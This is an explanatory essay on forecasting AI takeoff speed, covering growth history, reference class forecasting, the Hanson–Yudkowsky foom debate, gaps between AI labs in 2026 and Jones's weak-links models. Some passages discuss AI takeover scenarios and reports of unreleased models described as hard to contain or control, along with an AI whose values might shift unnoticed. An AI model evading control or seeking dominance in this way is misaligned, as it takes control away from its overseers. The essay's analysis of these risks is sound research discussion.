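# Outside-view arguments about AI takeoff speed: economic growth history and firms as evidence

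## Takeoff speed, base rates and the outside view

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. There is no earlier takeoff to measure, so forecasters have to estimate its speed indirectly. Some look at how fast comparable things have changed, including the world economy since farming began, past technologies, and firms, which already solve problems that no individual can and already try to improve themselves. This kind of forecast is an outside view, because it starts from how similar cases turned out instead of modeling the details of the case at hand. An inside view works from the causes in the particular case, which for AI include how much computing power the laboratories will have and how much of their research AI can take over.

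Some people expect AI to change little because growth in the richest countries has been steady for two centuries. Others expect another acceleration because growth has sped up markedly at least twice in the past ten thousand years. The speed of takeoff could affect the balance of power between countries. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the example of a country with a six-month lead in AI. If takeoff is fast enough to turn that into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country could probably impose its will on everyone else.

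### When, how fast, and by whom

Arguments about takeoff often conflate when it starts, how fast it goes, and how many parties take part. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the date and the speed separately. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the date earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. A year before the update, Eli Lifland had written in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that there was a 30% chance of less than a year between the full automation of coding and superintelligence, and a 60% chance of less than three years. That left 40% for a slower takeoff or no superintelligence at all. Someone could accept the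 2027 date and still think that one of those two outcomes is more likely than not.

The speed of a takeoff does not determine whether it is local, with one project pulling far ahead of the rest of the world, or shared across the whole economy. If many laboratories copied one another's advances within weeks, even a takeoff lasting a few months might leave none of them dominant. A project with a lead of several years could pull away even during a slow takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length over whether takeoff would be local.

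### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

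The argument establishes that there is a loop, but not how much each turn adds or how long a turn takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates these unknowns with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer. In the Chicago pile the average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small share of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If all the neutrons had been released immediately at fission, the same average would have doubled the count every tenth of a second.

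AI self-improvement faces a similar delay if it has to wait for new chip factories, whereas a system that improves by rewriting its software can repeat the cycle quickly. Yudkowsky therefore set out a range of cases: a "fizzle", in which each improvement makes the next one harder and progress stalls; a "combustion", in which AI adds to economic growth much as human inventors do; and an explosion of the kind Good described.

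### Measures of speed

The most direct measure of takeoff speed is the calendar time between two levels of ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts reproduces, called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. By that standard, most of the takeoffs under discussion today are moderate. The measure's weakness is that people mean different things by its endpoints, human-level AI and superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence more clearly, requiring that the system's lead over the best humans be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, but there is no agreed scale for measuring either gap.

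For that reason, Cotra prefers to look at effects in the outside world. One of her measures is how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in one calendar year once AI has automated scientists' thinking. Another is economic output, which AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used in a test he proposed in 2018. Under his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling, takeoff is fast.

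The "slow" in Christiano's slow takeoff is misleading. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, so his slow takeoff includes a stretch of growth about five times as fast as the recent rate. A slow takeoff can also come soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon and saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

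Smooth progress in AI can also fail the test. In a worked example from *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI can completely replace human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 to 4 units, where one unit is human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the total rose from just over 1 unit to 2 in those four years. That is slightly less than a doubling, but a little growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

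If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth of human output. In the four years before that, the economy has grown by about an eighth plus whatever humans added. Christiano's test therefore classifies the takeoff as fast, even though AI has improved as smoothly as in the previous case. World output may also be a late signal, because on the fast view that Cotra describes, software improves for months before physical technology improves much.

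### The outside view and the Edinburgh tram

The term "outside view" comes from the psychology of judgment. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people who forecast the outcome of a plan focus on its details and neglect the distribution of results from similar plans. They thought this neglect was perhaps the largest source of error in forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's own example. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in such projects, then tried to recall how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. About 40% had given up, and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert had known this when making the first estimate. The team carried on and took eight years.

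Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster picks a reference class, meaning a set of past projects similar enough to compare, and works out how often each size of overrun occurred in it. These frequencies are the base rates. The forecaster then places the new project in that distribution, moving it away from the average only where there is hard evidence that it differs. The forecaster does not try to predict what specifically will go wrong.

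Forecasts for Edinburgh's tram can be compared with the real outcome. In December 2007 the planners estimated that the first phase would cost £498 million, including a 15% risk allowance that they thought was 90% likely to be enough. They took an inside view to set the allowance, listing possible mishaps, estimating the likelihood and cost of each, and running a simulation over the list. The Department for Transport already had figures for a reference class of 46 rail projects. Half of such projects could be expected to overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. On those figures, an allowance with a 90% chance of being enough would have been about 70%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) calculate in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* that the tram overran by 52% in real terms, a fairly ordinary overrun for a rail project.

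The public inquiry later estimated the cost at £835.7 million, according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*. The initial budget was £545 million, and the line was shortened and opened in 2014 instead of 2011. The council's own total had been £776.7 million, but The Herald reported that the council had charged some costs to other budgets and left out the cost of borrowing.

The planners had made some use of past projects. In 2005 they classed the tram as standard civil engineering, a category whose data came from three road schemes, and in 2007 they pointed to seven light-rail lines, none of which had overrun by more than 25%. They were reassured by both comparisons, although each drew on few projects. A poorly chosen reference class can do as much harm as having none, and the right choice for AI is disputed.

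### How far the method has proved itself

The evidence that inside views go wrong is better than the evidence that outside views go right. Flyvbjerg found that roads cost on average about a fifth more than forecast, bridges and tunnels about a third more, and railways nearly 45% more, with no improvement over seventy years. Errors so consistently in one direction are a bias, which forecasters could in principle correct using past results. But none of the several hundred forecasts that he and his colleagues had reviewed was a reference class forecast, so they can't be used to compare the two methods.

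Some experimental evidence supports the outside view. New college students in one group expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. Students in another group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, then rated themselves 20% lower, which was still overconfident. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) reports that several governments, including those of the UK, Denmark and Switzerland, have adopted the method for large projects. But official adoption is weak evidence of accuracy, and much of the case for the method comes from Flyvbjerg, who developed it for the British government.

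The method should work best on projects that are new to the people planning them but use familiar technology, such as a city's first tram. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend starting with at least 20 to 30 past cases. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record. AI takeoff has both problems and very few cases, so an outside view of it is much rougher than a forecast for a railway. Roodman, who applies an outside view to the growth of the world economy, does not claim that it should overrule other views, and thinks most of its value comes from the tension between it and them.

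### Growth rates, doubling times and hyperbolas

Much of the evidence on takeoff is given as growth rates, which are easier to compare when converted to doubling times. If output grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g). For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives nearly the same answer.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Example |
|---|---|---|
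| 1.7% | 41 years | US output per person since 1820 (Roodman) |
| 3.7% | 19 years | World output, 2000 to 2019 (Roodman) |
| 18.9% | 4 years | The run-up in Christiano's test |
| 30% | 2.6 years | The usual threshold for "explosive growth" |
| 100% | 1 year | The fast doubling in Christiano's test |

The scale runs away quickly beyond that. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year.

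Under exponential growth the rate stays constant, so every doubling takes as long as the last. With y for output and s for the growth rate, the equation is dy/dt = s × y. Hyperbolic growth adds an exponent:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B), with B greater than zero.

The growth rate is now s × y^B, which rises as the economy gets bigger. If B = 1 and the economy starts out growing at 2.5% a year, its first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and so on. These intervals add up to 40 years, at which point the curve reaches infinity. In general, the time left until that point is 1/(B × the current growth rate). Such a curve still counts as slow under Christiano's test, because doublings of eight, four and two years all come before the one-year doubling.

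No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve must fail at some point, and a good fit to past data does not show when. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted one to 2,000 years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed. Population growth had fallen below the curve long before then, and was about 1% a year in 2020.

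### Bayes' rule in odds form

A base rate can serve as a prior, the probability given to a claim before counting the evidence specific to it. Bayes' rule determines how far that evidence should move the prior, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The rule is:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone who initially gives a takeoff of under a year a 1% probability needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%. Someone who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, needs a ratio of only 9. Evidence with a ratio of 10 would leave the first person at about 9% and the second at about 53%, even though they agree on the ratio.

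If two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two with a ratio of 10 each would also bring the first person to 50%. But two forecasts that extrapolate the same benchmark are close to being one piece of evidence. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, so a forecaster who finds no instance in 20 past cases should not start at zero. One common convention, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1 in 22, or about 4.5%.

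## The case that no single AI project will suddenly outrun the world

Robin Hanson expects AI to speed up economic growth enormously, but he does not expect one project to capture most of the gains. He thinks many firms and countries will take part in the takeoff, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, because each makes only a small part of the progress it depends on. He argued this in 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which makes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

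Hanson thinks "foom" is unlikely. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of it as a fast and local increase in an AI's capability. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and by the end the AI could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help improve other tools, sometimes in a circle where A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. If the circle is short and each link is strong, the set can improve very quickly for a while. UberTool thinks it has found such a set and asks a venture capitalist for millions to fund repeated rounds of improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep the main advances to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs are low enough, it plans to come out of hiding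 and dominate most industries.

Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that were big and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. Many firms have made tools, but none has ever owned a burst of that size.

His closest real example of someone trying it was Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. He saw before almost anyone else that computer tools would be unusually useful for improving one another, and he knew in some detail what they would look like. His team built a working hypertext system. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing,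 email and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, decades before most people used any of them. If a small group could get far ahead of the world by improving its own tools, Engelbart's team was very well placed to do it.

Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. His ideas were very influential, but the tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that Engelbart lacked only a few key ideas, and thinks a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made little difference. Most tools need thousands of small insights before they work well, and these usually build up across a large community of makers and users. A company that develops its tools in secret can't draw on most of that community.

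Engelbart's failure is weak statistical evidence because it is a single case. A team with a 10% chance of taking over the world would fail 90% of the time, and a team with a 1% chance would fail 99% of the time, so failure is only 1.1 times as likely for the second team. Hanson's explanation of why Engelbart failed is more useful, since it applies to any project that advances through many small improvements.

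### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but he attributed this to a weak feedback loop. A word processor makes it easier to type and rearrange text. Most of the work of writing, though, is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and Engelbart's software could not improve the parts of the brain that do this. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of a writer's effort that goes into typing and rearranging text, a gain he expected to be 20% would be only 2%. The same would hold for the work of inventing better software.

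Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that a large gain would not settle the matter, because it might happen only once. For example, he said, an optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) might make itself 50% faster, but it would be no better at finding further improvements. In the Chicago pile analogy, each neutron would be producing far less than one new neutron.

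Engelbart's team also relied on outsiders for nearly all the technology it used. If a firm makes 1% of the progress it benefits from, then making its researchers 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only half a percent. Even if each improvement leads to another, the gains may be too small to matter. Yudkowsky imagined a 50% gain that leads to another 10% and then another 1%. Together these make the firm about two-thirds more productive, which is far too little to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains.

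This explanation is close to Hanson's. Both men thought that a project can't outrun the world while the world supplies most of its progress, but they disagreed about whether this would stay true of AI projects. Yudkowsky expected AI to do more and more of the intellectual work that a firm now gets from outside. He pointed out that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would probably not let its owner take over the world, because making more of them requires a whole supply chain of chip factories. A machine that could build copies of itself from raw materials might give its owner that power.

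He applied the same reasoning to research. In one of his scenarios, several teams are racing to run copies of human minds on computers, and the copies think ten thousand times as fast as people. A team that finds an improvement fifty minutes before its rivals gains almost a year of research time, which it can spend looking for the next improvement. The teams might stay level if they traded all their advances, or if most of each team's progress came from the others. But small leads would be much more dangerous than they are between companies that have to build a new factory to profit from a new idea.

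Hanson answered with parts of an essay he had written in 1999, *Dreams of Autarky*. He argued that futurists tend to imagine small units that make everything they need, and forget how much wealth comes from trade. Many expect self-sufficient colonies in space, for example, even though there is little interest in building them under the sea or in Antarctica, where it would be easier. He thought people were making the same mistake when they imagined a factory or an AI that could do without the rest of the economy. The essay shows that such predictions have a poor record, but it doesn't rule out an AI that can do most kinds of research. Every self-sufficient project in the past would have had to replace millions of specialists with a few people, whereas an AI company could run many copies of one system.

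### What decides how far a leader pulls ahead

Hanson also compared AI projects to firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked how much better the best product would be than the others. He listed fifteen factors that affect the answer, several of which apply directly to AI.

How far one firm can get ahead depends partly on how "lumpy" the design is, meaning how much its quality depends on a few crucial choices. A firm that gets those choices right can finish far ahead, but when quality depends on many small choices, every firm gets some right and some wrong, and the products end up much alike. If quality is the sum of many equal and independent choices, the spread between firms, as a share of the total, shrinks with the square root of the number of choices. A product that depends on 10,000 choices would have a tenth of the relative spread of one that depends on 100.

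Leaks also keep competitors close to the leader, because the more they learn about its methods, the more they can copy. Shared standards make leaks more useful, since a technique that works in one firm's product is more likely to work in another's. Trade has a similar effect: if the leader buys parts from other firms, those firms gain when it does. Other factors widen the lead, such as early successes that fund later ones. With more competitors, the best is less far ahead of the second best but further ahead of the average.

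Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the original list and added "recursivity", meaning how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He gave most weight to recursivity and cumulative advantage, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the world when Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure what recursivity meant and saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

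In Hanson's reading of history, the factors that hold leaders back have tended to outweigh those that help them. The form of life from which we all descend seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, but the transitions to farming and industry had much less lopsided results. A few months before the debate, in *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson 2008), he gave three reasons why first movers might gain less with each transition.

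The most important reason may be that people can now share what they know. Where one lineage cannot learn from another, a useful innovation spreads mainly when those who have it displace those who don't. But hunters could learn farming from their neighbors, and factory owners could copy a rival's machines. Trade has also connected ever larger regions. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, which Hanson treated as the unit that industrialized. His remaining reason was that the economy now doubles in fewer generations, so a lineage with a head start has less time to outgrow the others before they catch up. He trusted this reason least, because the length of a generation could change. He concluded that inequality in the next transition would be moderate, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

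The trend rests on only four transitions, counting the first animal brains. Hanson's British example also complicates his argument, because Western Europe as a whole gained substantially relative to everyone outside it. A handful of AI companies could likewise keep pace with one another while leaving the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky made a related objection in the debate: AI systems might trade improvements among themselves and take off together, but people could not apply those improvements to their own brains. Hanson's argument is therefore only about whether one project will dominate. Even if he is right, a shared takeoff could still go badly for humanity.

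A commenter on the 2008 post raised a different problem, that AI advances might leak to rivals less than industrial advances did. Farming methods and machines are hard to hide, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers, where rivals cannot take it apart.

### Under 1% and over 10%

Early in the debate, Hanson gave a probability of less than 1% that a single hand-coded AI would change "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's probability was over 10%. The term "hand-coded" excludes computer emulations of a human brain, which Hanson thought would probably come first. Raising a probability from 1% to 10% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11.

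Today's AI fits neither description, because companies train it on large amounts of data rather than coding its abilities by hand or scanning a brain. Hanson has still applied the same reasoning to it. A LessWrong post, *robin hanson asks why not wait on ai risk*, quotes his view that recent machine learning systems were close to one another in ability and improving gradually. He also doubted that there was some lumpy essence of "betterness" for one project to discover. In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (Hanson 2022), he remarked that it seemed years since others in the discussion of AI risk had engaged with him.

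By April 2023 Hanson was, if anything, more confident that foom was unlikely. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Hanson 2023) he put its probability at much less than 1%. He wrote that very lumpy advances are rare, and so are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. Foom requires all three at once. It also requires the AI to become an agent whose values change radically, and its owners to fail to notice despite heavy testing and monitoring. The 2023 figure covers this whole chain of events, so it is not directly comparable with the 2008 figure, which covered only a sudden gain in power.

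Three independent conditions that each hold one time in ten will all hold one time in a thousand, but Hanson's conditions are probably not independent. An advance that rests on a few insights is easier to keep secret than one that rests on thousands, so lumpiness makes secrecy more likely. AI also already improves abilities across many fields, so forecasters should no longer treat breadth as unlikely. The low estimate then depends mostly on lumpiness and secrecy.

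Hanson doubts that one system will suddenly take over, but he still expects drastic change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his 2023 forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a roughly decade-long transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which output might double every few months.

### The gaps between AI developers in 2026

The best public models are close in capability. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, just behind those two.

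The lead has also changed hands. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, OpenAI led mostly unchallenged for three years, until almost all insiders agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. The article then calls the race between them "too close to call". If early success in AI made later success much easier, OpenAI's lead should have grown over those three years. Its loss of the lead is some evidence for Hanson, but Yudkowsky expected leads to widen once AI could do much of the research itself, and this period came before that.

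Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an idea of how long it takes the rest of the field to catch up:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long these models took to match earlier scores at the proprietary frontier. In early December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months on Epoch's index. It estimates 4.4 months from data on the length of the tasks that models can complete.
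- In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months before.

GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are good enough to compete for some of Anthropic's business. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues 2026), they can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Keeping a model on a private server has evidently not stopped competitors from matching it within months, so events so far have not borne out the commenter's worry about leaks. No company has gained the kind of lead Yudkowsky described, in which decades of technology arrive in a short time.

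A lag of a few months could still become a large gap in ability if progress sped up. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to one month and competitors still needed 4.4 months to catch up, the ratio would be about 21 (2^4.4).

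For the gap to stay small, copying has to speed up as fast as progress does. Hanson allowed for this in 2008 when he considered a first mover whose advantage lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, which would keep the ratio at 1.74 however fast AI improved. But it's not obvious that the fraction would stay fixed. AI could help competitors reproduce an advance more quickly, but they would still need enough chips to train and run their own version.

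These measurements also leave out models that companies have not released. Mills (2026) reported in a November Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The article drew on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some described them as hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Hanson was right to expect that the owners of a dangerous AI would notice, but they still have no reliable way to control it.

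Open models lag further behind the leading companies than public comparisons show, because companies finish models before releasing them. If a company finishes a model six months before release, an open model that is four months behind the public frontier is ten months behind the company's own. Two rivals both have much stronger unreleased models. This is evidence against either one suddenly pulling far ahead, but it does not show that the two are level, since public rankings leave those models out.

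Secrecy may also increase. Mills reports that employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did this, and used the models to do its own research, would be much closer to UberTool than Engelbart was. Competitors could no longer learn from using its latest product, although they could still hire its staff and buy similar chips. The value of a private lead would depend on how much of the research the models could do without outside help.

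## The case that AI will fit into two percent growth

Hanson doubts that one project will leave the rest behind, but he expects the world economy as a whole to speed up. Many economists doubt even that, at least for the next few decades. Their reference class is the United States since 1870, where income per person has grown by about 2% a year. Income fell well below that trend in the Depression and recovered during the Second World War. At 2% a year, income doubles every 35 years, so Americans are now about twenty times as rich as they were in 1870.

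The Stanford economist Charles Jones sets out the case in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes at length. Electric factories, combustion engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet have all arrived since the 1870s, when Thomas Edison was still experimenting with electric light. Many of the new technologies also made research easier, yet none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, without making its owner 100 million times as productive. Someone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have expected growth to take off.

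The obvious reading is that even great inventions have little effect on growth. Jones also suggests that they may have kept it from slowing down, in which case AI could be the next invention the economy needs just to stay at 2%. In slides for a May 2026 talk, he called this view pessimistic but possible. He also thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed growth up, and most of his argument is about how long that would take.

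The steady trend may also have depended on causes that cannot continue indefinitely. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) argues that growth in living standards ultimately depends on how fast the number of people looking for new ideas grows worldwide. Rising education and a rising share of spending on research have added to US growth since the 1950s, but neither can rise forever. If so, growth has no built-in tendency to stay at 2%, and an AI that could look for ideas would change its main cause.

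### Weak links

Jones explains the slow response to computers by "weak links". The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold, and the quality of the other parts could not make up for it. Businesses have the same problem. Apple has to design, manufacture, market and sell its phones, and a brilliant design is worth little if the factories can't make the phones.

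Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms shift from one task to another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of a task leads firms to use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. When the elasticity is below 1, the tasks are complements, and no amount of one can make up for having none of another.

Suppose output (Y) depends on two equally weighted tasks, A and B, with an elasticity of 0.5. The equation is:

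1/Y = ½ × 1/A + ½ × 1/B

If A and B both start at 1, so does output, Y. Making A ten times as productive raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as productive raises it to 1.98. If A becomes infinite, its term falls to zero and output reaches its limit of 2. The workers who used to do A could then move to B. If that doubled the amount of B, output would reach 4, a much larger but still finite gain.

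*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) derives a general formula. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP and the elasticity is σ, making those tasks infinitely productive multiplies GDP by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), provided nothing else changes. The table applies the formula to software, to all cognitive work, and to an economy where people still do only 5% of tasks by value.

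| Infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Every entry would be infinite with an elasticity of 1 or more. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labor. Software matters little in any column, but the result for 95% of tasks depends almost entirely on the elasticity. The estimates also come from an economy in which people could always do whatever machines could not, so they may not hold once machines can do nearly everything.

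In the middle row, an AI with unlimited ability at all cognitive work would raise GDP by only 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, at least until it began to automate other work. Such an AI would count as superintelligent by almost any definition. This is a problem for using growth to judge takeoff, because a complete takeoff in ability could happen while growth looked fairly ordinary. Jones adds that the harms could come before the benefits, because breaking one link can ruin a whole chain. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

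### How long the acceleration takes

Unlimited cognitive work would also produce new ideas, including ideas for automating the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti build this feedback into a second model, which they fit to US data since 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, which is the growth that more workers and equipment don't explain. Past growth came mostly from moving work from people to machines, which improve faster.

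They then project growth using two versions of the model. In the first, automation continues as in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. The second assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer run in Jones's slides from May, growth reaches 13% by 2040, which would double income in less than six years.

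Even in the slower version, growth would eventually rise far above 2%. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback in a single number, and growth explodes if it is 1 or more. In the slower version it is 0.95. With a population growing at 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year (0.95 × 1% ÷ 0.05), but the economy approaches that rate so gradually that growth looks normal for the first decades. If the feedback were 0.90, the final rate would be 9%. Small errors in the historical estimates could therefore greatly change the long-run forecast.

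Those estimates are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Errors in these figures would change the dates but not the general point that remaining bottlenecks slow growth.

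The dates also depend on how soon AI can do the remaining tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to happen earlier, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if AI did no research. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to how seriously each takes bottlenecks.

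Jones and Tonetti do not rule out full automation, and they cannot infer from the past whether it will happen. In the slower version, they compare an economy that eventually automates everything with one where 3% of tasks always need people. The two look the same for 75 years, but growth eventually explodes in the first and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second.

### AI as normal technology

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch to machines as soon as machines are cheaper, but real firms take longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think this delay will help spread AI's economic effects over decades, even if the technology improves very quickly. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world.

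They distinguish several stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws and new ways of organizing work. A sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy, because each later stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

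Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing plants. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's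 tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing games it could safely lose, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because engineers could not let them learn by crashing.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users and that the most aggressive ones would set the pace. Hospitals may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Another found that use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show that people can start using AI very quickly, but they measure the number of users rather than hours of use, so they do not refute the finding that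 AI did only a small share of the work.

The group's argument about who has to adopt AI matters more for takeoff. In its scenario, the most important users are the AI companies, followed by governments and the military. The companies face few regulations, know the technology better than anyone and already use their latest models in research. If AI can speed up its own development inside a few laboratories, it could become far more capable before most hospitals and factories have changed. The electricity example has little bearing on that possibility, because electricity could not do the research needed to improve its own generation.

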